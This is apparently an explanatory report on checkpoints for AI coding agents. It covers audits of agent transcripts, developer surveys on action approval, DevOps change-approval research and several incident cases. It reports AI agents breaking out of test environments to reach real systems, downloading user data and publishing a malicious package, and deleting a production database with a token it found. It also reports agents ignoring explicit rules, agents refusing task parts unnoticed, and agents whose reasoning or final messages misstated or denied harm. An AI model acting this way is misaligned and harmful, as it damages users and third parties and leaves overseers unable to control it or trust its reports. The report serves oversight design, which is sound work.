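The July search also missed an incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent overlooked a set of sessions that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. One contained a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

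| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | About seven months |
| Earliest of the three incidents reported in July | April 2026 | Late July 2026 | About three months |
| False tip sent to the police | 18 July 2026 | By 7 October 2026 | More than two months |

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records from evaluations, training, subagents (agents that work for another agent) and other sources. The records did not come from a search of customers' ordinary sessions. A first pass flagged 9.2 million records, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged records, which would have taken people about 770,000 hours at five minutes each.

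The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That makes a large undiscovered set of similar break-ins unlikely, but four incidents are a small test. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of catching all four. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search, so an unfamiliar kind of harm might be harder to find.

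All four incidents had the same cause, an open internet connection in tests built by the same outside partner, so finding the first justified a search for the others. But routine auditing didn't lead to the first discovery or the later one. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the July search, and the January case was found during preparations for METR's review.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins only when the company knows about it. The article also suggests that few other developers could run a search this large. A company that reads few of its agents' records may therefore have little to report, even if many incidents have occurred.

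### Harm that a later review can't undo

Anthropic reported in September that, in one of the four break-ins, Claude Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. Telling the company months later could help it secure its systems but could not undo the download.

In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. Fifteen outside systems ran it before the registry's security system removed it about an hour later. An audit of finished sessions could not have prevented this, even with a delay of only thirty minutes, because the session was still running when the package went online.

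A monitor checking the record during the session would have had plenty of time to raise an alert. The agent had settled on its plan by about the 70th action and published the package at about the 1,400th. The sessions in these incidents took between 10 and 34 hours, so if the actions were evenly spaced, at least seven hours passed between the plan and the publication. A person who receives an alert can interrupt the session without having watched it from the start.

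Other harms take a single step. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several kinds of unintended action on real websites and servers, including submitting sensitive forms. Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the break-ins and describes their real-world impact as minimal.

One of the forms belonged to the police in Philadelphia. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form saying that it might have information about a case. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report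 that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the submission.

The false tip did little damage only because a check at the receiving end marked it as spam, so it never went to the police as a lead. They found it in the website's records. If it had reached a detective, Anthropic's review would have come far too late to save the detective's time or spare the victim's family.

Action approval would have suited this case, since a person could have seen within seconds that the agent was about to send the police a made-up tip. But automated tests run in large numbers, often with nobody present to respond to approval requests. Blocking the agent from real websites requires less human attention. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has now cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

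Reviews are better than action approvals at finding things an agent failed to do, because an agent doesn't ask for permission to leave something out. According to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic disclosed a case in which Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task and the people running them didn't notice. A manual review found the problem three days later.

### Reviewers who believe the agent's explanation

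A session record usually contains the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The reasoning can help a reviewer understand why the agent did something, but it can also mislead.

In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The models' reasoning contained repeated statements that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation, and Anthropic largely took these statements at face value. In September, after a closer study, Anthropic concluded that the reasoning was biased and that its own claims about what the models believed had been too strong.

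Separate copies of Claude Mythos 5, the same model that ran the session, reviewed the results of individual actions one at a time, without the session history. They judged that 79% of these results probably came from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly identified a result as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also tested whether its automatic checks would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, caught them reliably. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three main incidents. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning after the fact caught all the incidents except the one involving Mythos 5, which it missed because it relied on the agent's account that the environment was simulated and no real harm was possible.

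Anthropic knew about the incidents before it ran these tests, so the results may make the new monitors look better than they are. The failure is more informative than the successes because it supports the decision to withhold the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier. It also suggests that human auditors should look at what an agent did before reading its explanation. An auditor who starts with the explanation may only check whether the actions fit it.

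Researchers run control evaluations, which test whether a set of safeguards would still prevent serious harm if an agent deliberately worked against them. In its September assessment, Anthropic warned that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance.

### What the measured rates describe

An audit's estimate of how often something goes wrong applies only to sessions like the ones it covered. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines capture-the-flag tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In Anthropic's July search, the equivalent figure was 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500.

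The UK institute tested a single model, which it had deliberately given internet access, while Anthropic's search covered many different tests and several models. In both cases the models had instructions to hack something and lacked the safeguards of the public products, so we can infer little from either rate about a coding agent fixing a payment page.

The two rates also require different kinds of audit. At the rate in the UK tests, three randomly chosen runs would have a slightly better than even chance of including a bad one. In Anthropic's tests, the same chance would have required the 15,400 runs mentioned earlier. A team that starts using an agent for a new kind of work should therefore read about ten sessions in full at the beginning. That takes five hours at half an hour each, and if a fifth of all sessions are bad, the ten have about a 90% chance of including at least one bad session.

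For rarer problems, only automatic screening can cover enough material. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports what Anthropic's offline monitoring found for Claude Mythos Preview, as shares of completions (single responses by the model):

| Behaviour | Share of completions |
|---|---|
| Getting around a restriction | Less than 0.01% |
| Gaining extra permissions through a subagent | Less than 0.01% |
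| Clear dishonesty | Less than 0.0002% |
| Unauthorised transfer of data | Less than 0.0002% |

These shares would be larger if Anthropic had counted sessions instead of completions, because an agent's session can easily contain 100 completions. If 1 in 10,000 completions involves getting around a restriction, and these are spread evenly, about 1% of such sessions contain at least one. A team that runs 1,000 of these sessions a week could expect it to happen in about ten of them.

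Rates like these are most useful for checking whether a change has worked. Suppose a company retrains its agent and the true rate falls from 1 in 10,000 completions to 1 in 20,000. A monitor run on a million completions before the change and a million after would flag about 100 cases and then about 50, a drop that is unlikely to be chance. People reading 1,000 completions each time would probably find no cases in either sample.

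However, the monitor's count leaves out any harmful sessions it fails to detect, and estimating how many it missed takes a lot of human reading. Suppose a monitor screens a million sessions and correctly flags 500 as harmful. People then read 3,000 of the sessions it passed and find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the passed sessions could still be harmful, which is about 1,000 sessions, or twice as many as the monitor found.

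### Using the records to repair other checks

After the July incidents, Anthropic moved some of its checks from the finished record to the moment before an action, in changes it described on 31 August. A new classifier monitors high-risk tests for attempts to leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, who can study the record without hurrying because the agent has already stopped.

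Anthropic also now asks the outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to confirm before each test that the environment has no internet access, to tell the model explicitly what is off limits, and to monitor it throughout. None of these measures requires a person to approve individual actions.

The company kept reviewing records afterwards. It extended that monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents, and it searched the records of recent internal tests for weaknesses in the test environments. The search found no case of a model breaking through a properly configured barrier. It found several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none had led to a break-in outside.

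Those mistakes illustrate what an audit can contribute. A person approving each action might have seen nothing objectionable, and a merge reviewer would have had no diff to read. Anthropic learned from the records where the barriers had gaps and could start closing them before a later session did serious damage through one.

An audit helps only if people act on its findings. Anthropic also screens its training environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on, for flaws that would reward cheating. In some cases the monitors correctly flagged an environment, but human reviewers dismissed the flag as a false alarm and the environment stayed in use. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

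The person who reads the flagged sessions therefore has a catch rate too, and a team can measure it with little work. If reviewers dismiss 40 flags a week, a second person could reread five of them at random without seeing the first reviewer's decision. At half an hour each, that takes two and a half hours a week.

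## What surveys say about approval and review practice

A session record shows that someone approved a command, but not whether they read it first. Survey respondents can say whether they did, and when they would like an agent to stop and check with them. The answers depend on how well people know their own habits and how honestly they describe them, so surveys are better evidence about preferences than about behaviour.

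### A survey of 203 developers

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed current users of coding agents. They recruited for five weeks in August and September 2026, first through social media posts and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn, and then through Prolific, a platform that supplies paid survey participants. Participants could receive $6. Many submissions were unusable.

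| Screening step | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | | 583 |
| Incomplete, duplicate, failed an attention check, admitted to being a bot, or similar | 122 | 461 |
| Finished too quickly | 251 | 210 |
| Looked fraudulent when the researchers read them | 7 | 203 |

One of the last seven included an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", presumably pasted from a chatbot.

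The time limit removed by far the most responses, including two thirds of the social media responses that had passed the first step, but none from Prolific. Some of the people it removed may have been real developers who click through surveys quickly, and they may do the same with approval requests. If so, the remaining sample looks more careful than developers in general. The main results still pointed in the same direction in both recruitment groups.

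### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues asked how often people approved seven types of agent action without close review. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type without close review.

Of the 105 people who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other 97. This gap may be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real difference. If the true figure for the others is 67%, the figure for careful reviewers could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%.

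The habit of approving actions without much reading seems to be concentrated in particular people. For every type of action, at least 21% of developers approve this way. If doing so for one type were unrelated to doing so for another, at least 81% of developers would do it for one or more types. The actual figure is 64%, so the same people must be approving several types without much reading. This suggests that some people are much better approvers than others, which Anthropic's experiment with planted commands couldn't show.

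Developers who inspect diffs were less likely to give unchecked approval to four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and changes to databases or deployment settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. It's also possible that people who read diffs read everything more closely.

Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in autonomy ratings, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2%. Under the expected-loss rule, autonomy should depend mainly on what could go wrong. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions together instead of leaving them to individual habit.

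Approving a request without close review is sometimes reasonable, since nobody needs to study a familiar test command. The survey also included no question about allow-rules, which affect how many of the requests that still need approval are routine.

Merge review is also under strain. In the survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce, and half said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Yet only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Most of the sample used Claude Code, which saves a record of every session, so many of the other 80% probably have records they never read.

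### When developers want the agent to ask

When Wu and colleagues asked why people step in while an agent is working, the most common answers had little to do with danger:

| Reason for stepping in | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the developer had requested | 51% |
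| It was about to change files it shouldn't touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

A plan can reveal the first two problems before the agent has changed anything. For example, if the online shop wanted to stop accidental double clicks but the agent planned to refuse any second order from the same customer that day, a developer could correct that in one sentence. Developers already give agents less autonomy in planning than in any other activity. Only 34% let agents plan with a high degree of autonomy, compared with 53% for testing.

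The third problem appears only once work has begun, but the harness or the agent can compare the work with an approved plan. Among people who step in because agents change too much, 59% wanted the agent to check with them when it departs from its plan, compared with 34% of everyone else. People who step in over misunderstandings were more likely to want the agent to ask when their instructions are ambiguous (66% against 40%). Across the whole sample, 57% wanted this.

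This is good support for plan approval as a way to avoid misdirected work. It's weaker support for plan approval as protection against serious harm, because the percentages show how many people gave each reason, not how often each problem occurs or how much it costs. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in 10, wasting $50 of work each time, and destroys production data in one task in 10,000, at a cost of $50,000. Each problem then costs an average of $5 per task, but a developer would step in a thousand times as often for the first.

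Of the developers surveyed, 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, almost twice the share who step in over risky commands. A plan can't replace that check because it doesn't show the actual commands.

But people who want to be asked may still approve what they shouldn't, as many did in Yan's experiment.

Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned more reliable work. About a third wanted to see what the agent was doing and why, another third wanted firm limits on what it could do, and 19% wanted to be able to undo its mistakes. One participant wanted to decide exactly what the agent could access, change, delete or deploy, without supervising each action. Permissions set in advance would help that developer more than additional approval requests.

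### Why people who know the risks approve more

Nearly three quarters of the developers knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as passwords written into generated code. Of these 147 people, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported no such knowledge.

Learning about incidents seems unlikely to make people careless, and the pattern can arise without any such effect. Developers who handle many approval requests have more chances to hear about incidents and more reason to stop reading the requests. The following table shows 1,000 imaginary developers, grouped by how many requests they receive. Within each group, knowing about incidents makes no difference.

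| | Know of an incident | Of these, often approve without close review | Know of none | Of these, often approve without close review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 with many requests | 540 | 459 (85%) | 60 | 51 (85%) |
| 400 with few requests | 200 | 60 (30%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| All 1,000 | 740 | 519 (70%) | 260 | 111 (43%) |

The bottom row reproduces the survey's percentages. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the gap barely shrank. But they didn't measure how many requests each person answered, and one daily user may answer five while another answers two hundred.

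Knowing the risks may also change how people describe their own reviewing. Someone who has read about a deleted database may realise that a two-second glance isn't a close review, while someone who hasn't may sincerely call it one. Careless approval may also come first, with people learning about bad practices from what their own agents have done.

The size of the gap is uncertain too, because the comparison group has only 46 people. Among participants recruited through social media, some estimates were too imprecise to show whether there was any difference.

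Awareness is not enough, since 103 of the 147 people in the survey who knew about incidents still often approved actions without close review. The survey doesn't show that security training backfires, however. The 65 developers who work on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving actions without close review more than others did, for six of the seven types of action. The number of requests could explain that as well, but a team can't assume that people working on dangerous systems will read more carefully.

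### Approval boards in operations

Companies had to decide who should approve changes to live systems long before agents made any. One traditional answer is a change advisory board, a group from outside the development team that decides which proposed changes may go ahead. The alternative is peer review, such as a merge review by a teammate.

Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* compared these approaches using more than 9,200 survey responses. (DevOps is close cooperation between the people who write software and those who run it.) Organisations that required outside approval released changes more slowly and restored service no faster after a failure. Outside approval had a negligible effect on the number of changes that failed. Teams that relied on peer review performed better.

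DORA, a research group that is now part of Google Cloud, returned to the question in *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, which had almost 1,000 respondents. DORA sorted them into four groups by how quickly and reliably they delivered software. The best group contained 20% of respondents and the worst 12%.

| Measure | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| How often they deploy | Several times a day | Between once a month and once every six months |
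| Time from commit to live system | Less than a day | One to six months |
| Time to restore service | Less than an hour | A week to a month |
| Changes that cause a failure needing repair | 0–15% | 46–60% |

In DORA's survey, respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be in the worst-performing group if significant changes needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager. They were 1.8 times as likely to be in the best-performing group if they clearly understood how to get a change approved. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes, and it recommends peer review backed by automated tests.

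The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence against boards than it seems, because two of the four measures are about speed, and a board that meets once a week slows down releases by design. A company might accept the delay if fewer changes failed, so the lack of an effect on failures is the more important result. Boards may catch very little, or they may catch some bad changes while causing other failures. DORA found that adding approvals slows the process and leads teams to release larger batches less often, and that such batches carry a higher risk of failure.

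### Whether the boards are to blame

DORA surveyed everyone at a single point in time, so its results can't establish whether the board or the poor performance came first. DORA notes that organisations often respond to release problems by adding approvals. For example, a bank might set up a board after three bad outages. If it answered the survey the next month, it would count as a poor performer with formal approval, even if the board was starting to help.

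A third factor, such as old and fragile systems, could also lead to both more failures and stricter approval. DORA accounted for industry and for companies with more than 5,000 employees, which performed worse, but companies within an industry may still differ in how old and fragile their systems are.

The respondents were not a random sample either. DORA advertised the survey through email lists and social media and asked people to share it, which it acknowledges probably limited the sample to organisations already familiar with DevOps. Many people in that community dislike approval boards, and someone frustrated by slow releases may be quicker to describe the process as burdensome. DORA gives a margin of error of 3%, but that calculation is valid only for a random sample. To measure how its board affects failures, a company could send a random half of its medium-risk changes to the board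 and compare failures between the two halves.

For agents, the DORA research applies mostly to deployment approval. It gives a team some reason not to send every change to a distant approver, but no reason to take approval of live-data deletions away from a database administrator. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. It also criticises processes that treat all changes equally, and advises teams to flag high-risk changes early for closer examination. The expected-loss rule leads to the same advice.

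### AI and the pressure on peer review

DORA's later surveys cover AI, but not approval boards for agents. In *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) concluded from nearly 5,000 responses that AI amplifies the strengths of good organisations and the problems of struggling ones. Harvey (2025) summarises the results in *DORA 2025*, writing that AI speeds up delivery but often reduces stability.

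More code may be overwhelming the people who check it. InfoQ (2026) describes a DORA guide to the financial return on AI tools, which counts instability as a cost and warns that faster output can overload manual review. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, October 2026) reports on a survey by the toolmaker JetBrains in which teams also described pressure on reviews. These sources show that people feel the strain, but they don't measure how many more defects reviewers miss.

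That pressure complicates DORA's advice to replace boards with peer review. Only 21% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they relied on another developer to review the agent's code, though about a third of the sample were freelance or independent and may have had no colleague to ask. Before a company replaces its board with peer review, it should check that peers still review every change.

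## What incident reports show about missing and failed checkpoints

Surveys and usage records mostly describe ordinary work, in which serious harm is rare. An incident report traces a specific harm back to its causes, so it can show which checkpoint was missing, how long people had to react and whether the damage was permanent. Incident reports can't show how often the same checkpoint succeeds, because people seldom report harm that was prevented.

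### What the collections count

For YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports of file misuse from February 2024 to March 2026 and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, about three quarters, the harness approved actions automatically, so nobody looked at them before they ran. In 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do. Six reports involved both problems.

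Attentive reviewers would have prevented fewer than 105 disasters, however. Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm, while the others describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that might lead to harm. Many of the incidents also had several causes. The model's mistakes contributed in 168 reports, and shortcomings of the harness contributed in 218.

Where the outcome is clear, users could easily undo the harm in 31% of cases and needed substantial effort in another 29%. In the remaining 40%, they couldn't undo it completely. Yet 83% of users noticed the harm at once, where the timing is clear, so faster detection would often have made no difference. (The 83% is probably too high, because people don't report losses they haven't discovered.)

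Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 episodes from public reports about Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In 16 of them, the person noticed the problem only after it had done damage. In nine, the person noticed while the action was under way, and in five, after it had finished but before it had further effects. No report described anyone noticing before the action began.

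That zero is less striking given how Yan chose episodes. Yan included only those in which an agent's action, or a change in its controls, had real consequences, which would exclude cases where a developer read a request, spotted the danger and refused.

When people tried to stop the agent, they contained the problem fully in 6 episodes, partly in 8 and not at all in 8. In the other 8, nobody tried or the result is unclear. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, but then reverted its changes with a command that can destroy unsaved work, without checking whether there was any.

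Late discovery of damage can also make backups useless. In one case, Claude Code corrupted a user's file, and the user didn't discover it until days later. By then the backups contained the damaged version, so restoring from them brought the corruption back.

People often relied on protection that covered less than they thought. In 17 of the 30 episodes, a control existed, but the person couldn't see what it applied to. In five, the person treated a written instruction to the agent as though software enforced it. Only three involved the failure of a control that the person had understood correctly. Yan coded the cases alone and chose well-documented ones, so these counts describe the sample rather than agents in general.

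A much larger search also found that written instructions give weak protection. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) started from 16,586 issues that users had filed about coding tools and confirmed 547 failures during ordinary work. It rated 326 of these (60%) as high or critical in severity. The agent broke an explicit instruction or limit in 221 cases, and users lost data in 170.

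Bug fixing and setup work account for over 65% of the 547 failures. Al Hasan and Biswas had no count of the tasks that went well, so this may only reflect what people use agents for most. But about two thirds of the failures in those two kinds of work were of high or critical severity, compared with under half for documentation and optimisation. This gives a team some reason to focus on tasks that change the state of a system.

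*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 199 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and gives each a main cause. One category, unchecked authority, covers serious actions that an organisation would normally restrict or make an employee confirm. Another is prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in something it reads.

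| Main cause | All 199 incidents | The 72 with real-world harm |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority | 27 | 21 |
| Agent went beyond its task | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target, such as the wrong database | 25 | 23 |
| Agent ignored an explicit rule | 8 | 7 |
| Other | 30 | 9 |

Prompt injection is the most common category in the full catalogue because researchers often demonstrate such attacks on real products. Among incidents that harmed someone, unchecked authority accounts for 29% and wrong targets for 32%. A person asked to approve the action could in principle have stopped either kind, though a request for the wrong database can look much like a request for the right one.

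These counts can't simply be added together. Three of the four collections rely heavily on public issue trackers for the same few products, so one incident may appear in several of them.

### Amazon's Cost Explorer, December 2025

In December 2025, a disruption hit Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times, citing four Amazon employees, blamed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, for pushing code to the live system, according to a summary in The Stack. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". The employee said there had been two such outages in recent months and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

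Amazon blamed user error instead. It said someone had misconfigured a role (the set of permissions under which a person or program works), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption was brief, affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer enquiries. Amazon called the claim about a second outage entirely false.

The two sides disagree about whether there was a second outage, but their accounts of the first are largely compatible, since a role can be too broad and an engineer can also let an agent use it without watching. The same checkpoints might have helped whether this is called "user error" or an "AI-caused outage".

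Amazon's spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action unless the user configures it otherwise, so at least one checkpoint was available. Neither side has said whether the engineer turned off these requests, approved the harmful action or never saw a request. They also haven't published the time between the agent's decision and the disruption, so outsiders can't tell how long a person had to react.

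Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the Kiro incident in a simulated cloud environment, but no model repeated the harm. They note the same gap in reports of such cases, which describe the harmful command but little of the session that led up to it.

Afterwards, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access. This could stop an overly broad role from reaching live systems, and it needs far less attention than approving every command. However, the reviewer can't know what an agent will later do with the access. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

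### Amazon's online shop, March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. During one, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). More than 22,000 people reported problems to an outage tracker, and Amazon blamed a software deployment (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*).

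The Financial Times reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, and that someone removed the reference before managers were due to discuss it. The newspaper also reported a new rule requiring senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

Amazon told Fortune that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved AI at all. In the one that did, an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing the sign-off rule. But CNBC obtained internal documents in which the senior vice president in charge promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the shop.

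Some of this disagreement is about wording. If an engineer makes a change on an agent's advice, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. Amazon could also add friction to critical deployments without requiring a senior engineer's approval. But "one incident" and "a series of incidents" can't both describe AI's part in the same events, and nobody outside the company can check which is right.

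According to Amazon, the engineer was the checkpoint that failed. The agent only gave advice, so the engineer could take as long as they liked to check it before acting, but they did not know the wiki was out of date. They would not have learned this from a longer pause or another approval button, but they might have from a colleague who knew the system.

A senior engineer's sign-off could therefore have helped if that engineer knew the wiki page was outdated. DORA's evidence against formal approval is mostly about external boards, so it doesn't show whether this kind of review works. Correcting the wiki would take less work and protect every later reader without requiring approvals. Amazon hasn't said what review the change went through before deployment, or whether this incident was the six-hour outage.

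### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and customers. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a storage disk) at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

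The volume held the live database. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, describes how the agent deleted both the database and the backups stored with it. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the deletion took nine seconds and the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

Several protections existed, but none stopped this action. The agent ignored an instruction not to do anything destructive or irreversible without explicit permission. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but only if they made it on the dashboard, the web page that people use. Abdelwahab, Railway's head of solutions, confirms that deletions made through the API, the separate interface that programs use, were immediate and final.

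The agent also had far more access than its task required. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that the agent had found a long-lived token, a kind of password for programs, on a developer's machine. The token gave access to the whole account. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Railway's API required no confirmation, and the newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old.

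The deletion took nine seconds, so nobody could have interrupted it. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the volume was already gone. Railway recovered the data about two days later. Crane had no way of knowing that it would, and the car rental companies had to work without their records in the meantime.

Railway then extended the 48-hour window to deletions through the API. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* adds that the two companies were working together on further improvements to Railway's tools. If the window, which requires no attention in advance, had covered the API in April, Crane could have reversed the deletion after ten minutes and had a short outage instead of a 30-hour one.

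It also makes approval less valuable. In the earlier example, asking before a deletion that could cost $50,000 was worthwhile if more than about 1 in 6,800 such commands was harmful. If the team can reverse the deletion and loses only $500 in working time, asking is worthwhile only if more than about 1 in 68 is harmful. But the window covers only whole volumes. If the online shop's agent empties the table of orders, the volume still exists, so Railway has nothing to restore.

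Railway had a warning eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. On 13 April, another customer lost a volume and asked for help in a Railway support thread titled *Postgress volume lost*. An employee replied that API deletions were permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway documented this difference but changed the API only after the PocketOS case.

### Deleted notes and an unnoticed bill

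In one of Yan's episodes, a person asked Gemini CLI to clean up their notes. They wanted the agent to leave recent files alone and show them a list of old, unused ones before deleting those. The agent deleted thousands of current notes, and there was no backup. A commenter pointed out that the request had no punctuation and was easy to misread, so Yan attributes the loss to both an ambiguous instruction and a missing confirmation step.

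The user had sensibly asked to approve the plan first, since a glance at the list would probably have shown that it included recent notes. But whether the agent waited depended only on how the model interpreted the request. In Claude Code's plan mode, the harness normally enforces the wait. Where people in Yan's episodes described changing how they worked, they moved toward enforcement in software, for example by adding a program that checks every write by a subagent before it happens.

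Other harm builds up slowly enough for a late check to help. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked Claude Code to set up a database on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for 35 megabytes of data. Without warning about the price, the agent chose a database meant for large companies, at $375 a month, and created duplicates of other services. The developer found out six months later from a bill of $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30.

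Anyone who had looked at the account during those six months could have stopped the spending. A check at the end of the first month would have limited the loss to about $400. Someone approving the original command might have missed the problem, because a command can specify a type of database without showing its price.

### Which checkpoints came in time

The table compares the five cases. "Prevent" and "limit" mean the checkpoint would have come early enough to prevent or limit the harm. "Reveal" means it could only have exposed the harm afterwards.

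| Case | Plan approval | Action approval | Interruption | Merge review or deployment approval | Sampled audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer | Prevent, if the plan mentioned the live system | Prevent | Unclear, no timings published | Prevent, if the change passed through one | Reveal |
| Amazon's shop (the incident involving AI) | No agent plan to approve | None, because the engineer acted | None, for the same reason | Prevent | Reveal |
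| PocketOS | None, because the deletion wasn't part of the task | Prevent | Too late after nine seconds | None, because there was no diff | Reveal |
| Deleted notes | Prevent | Prevent | Limit | None, because there was no diff | Reveal |
| Azure bill | Prevent | Prevent | Limit | Prevent | Limit |

Action approval could have prevented the harm in four of the five cases, more than any other checkpoint. This is partly due to which cases become public. A deleted database is more newsworthy than a wrong price on a payment page, which is the kind of error merge review is meant to catch.

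Even a timely checkpoint works only if the person recognises the danger. If people had refused the harmful step in each of these four cases at the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, the chance that they would have stopped none of them is about 56% (0.864⁴).

Wang and colleagues tested what a perfect approver could achieve. They rebuilt reported incidents as simulations and, in some runs, added a program that played the user and approved only actions the task had asked for. Across five models, none of the 135 sessions with this simulated user ended in harm. But one model completed only 7 of 27 tasks under this rule, compared with 94 of 234 without any safeguard. The two sets of tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that even well-informed refusals can stop a good deal of useful work.

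### Hindsight

A harmful command is harder for a reviewer to catch than it seems after the incident, because it arrives as one request among many. The command that deleted PocketOS's database identified the volume by a code of letters and digits. An approver would have had to look up the code to learn that the volume belonged to the live system, during a task that was supposed to involve only a test environment.

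Some harmful actions look routine to the person asked to approve them. Wang and colleagues recreated the incident in which Replit's agent deleted a live database, with a project whose tests used the same database as the live site. Running the tests to check a fix erased 1,206 production records. Current models ran the tests and erased the records in about half of the runs. The approver would have seen an ordinary command to run the tests, and a team might well have had a standing rule to allow it.

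The reviewer needs to know that the tests use the live database, but the command doesn't show this. The project's introductory file did mention it, so a person who had read it could have refused the command. An approval screen that showed what the command would do, like the one Hossain and colleagues tested, could help. Giving the tests their own database would help more, because the same command would then be harmless. The production records survived in all 15 of Wang and colleagues' control runs, where the tests used a temporary database.

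Mallett quotes the PocketOS agent admitting that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because it wrote the explanation after the event, in answer to a question. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

### What never becomes a report

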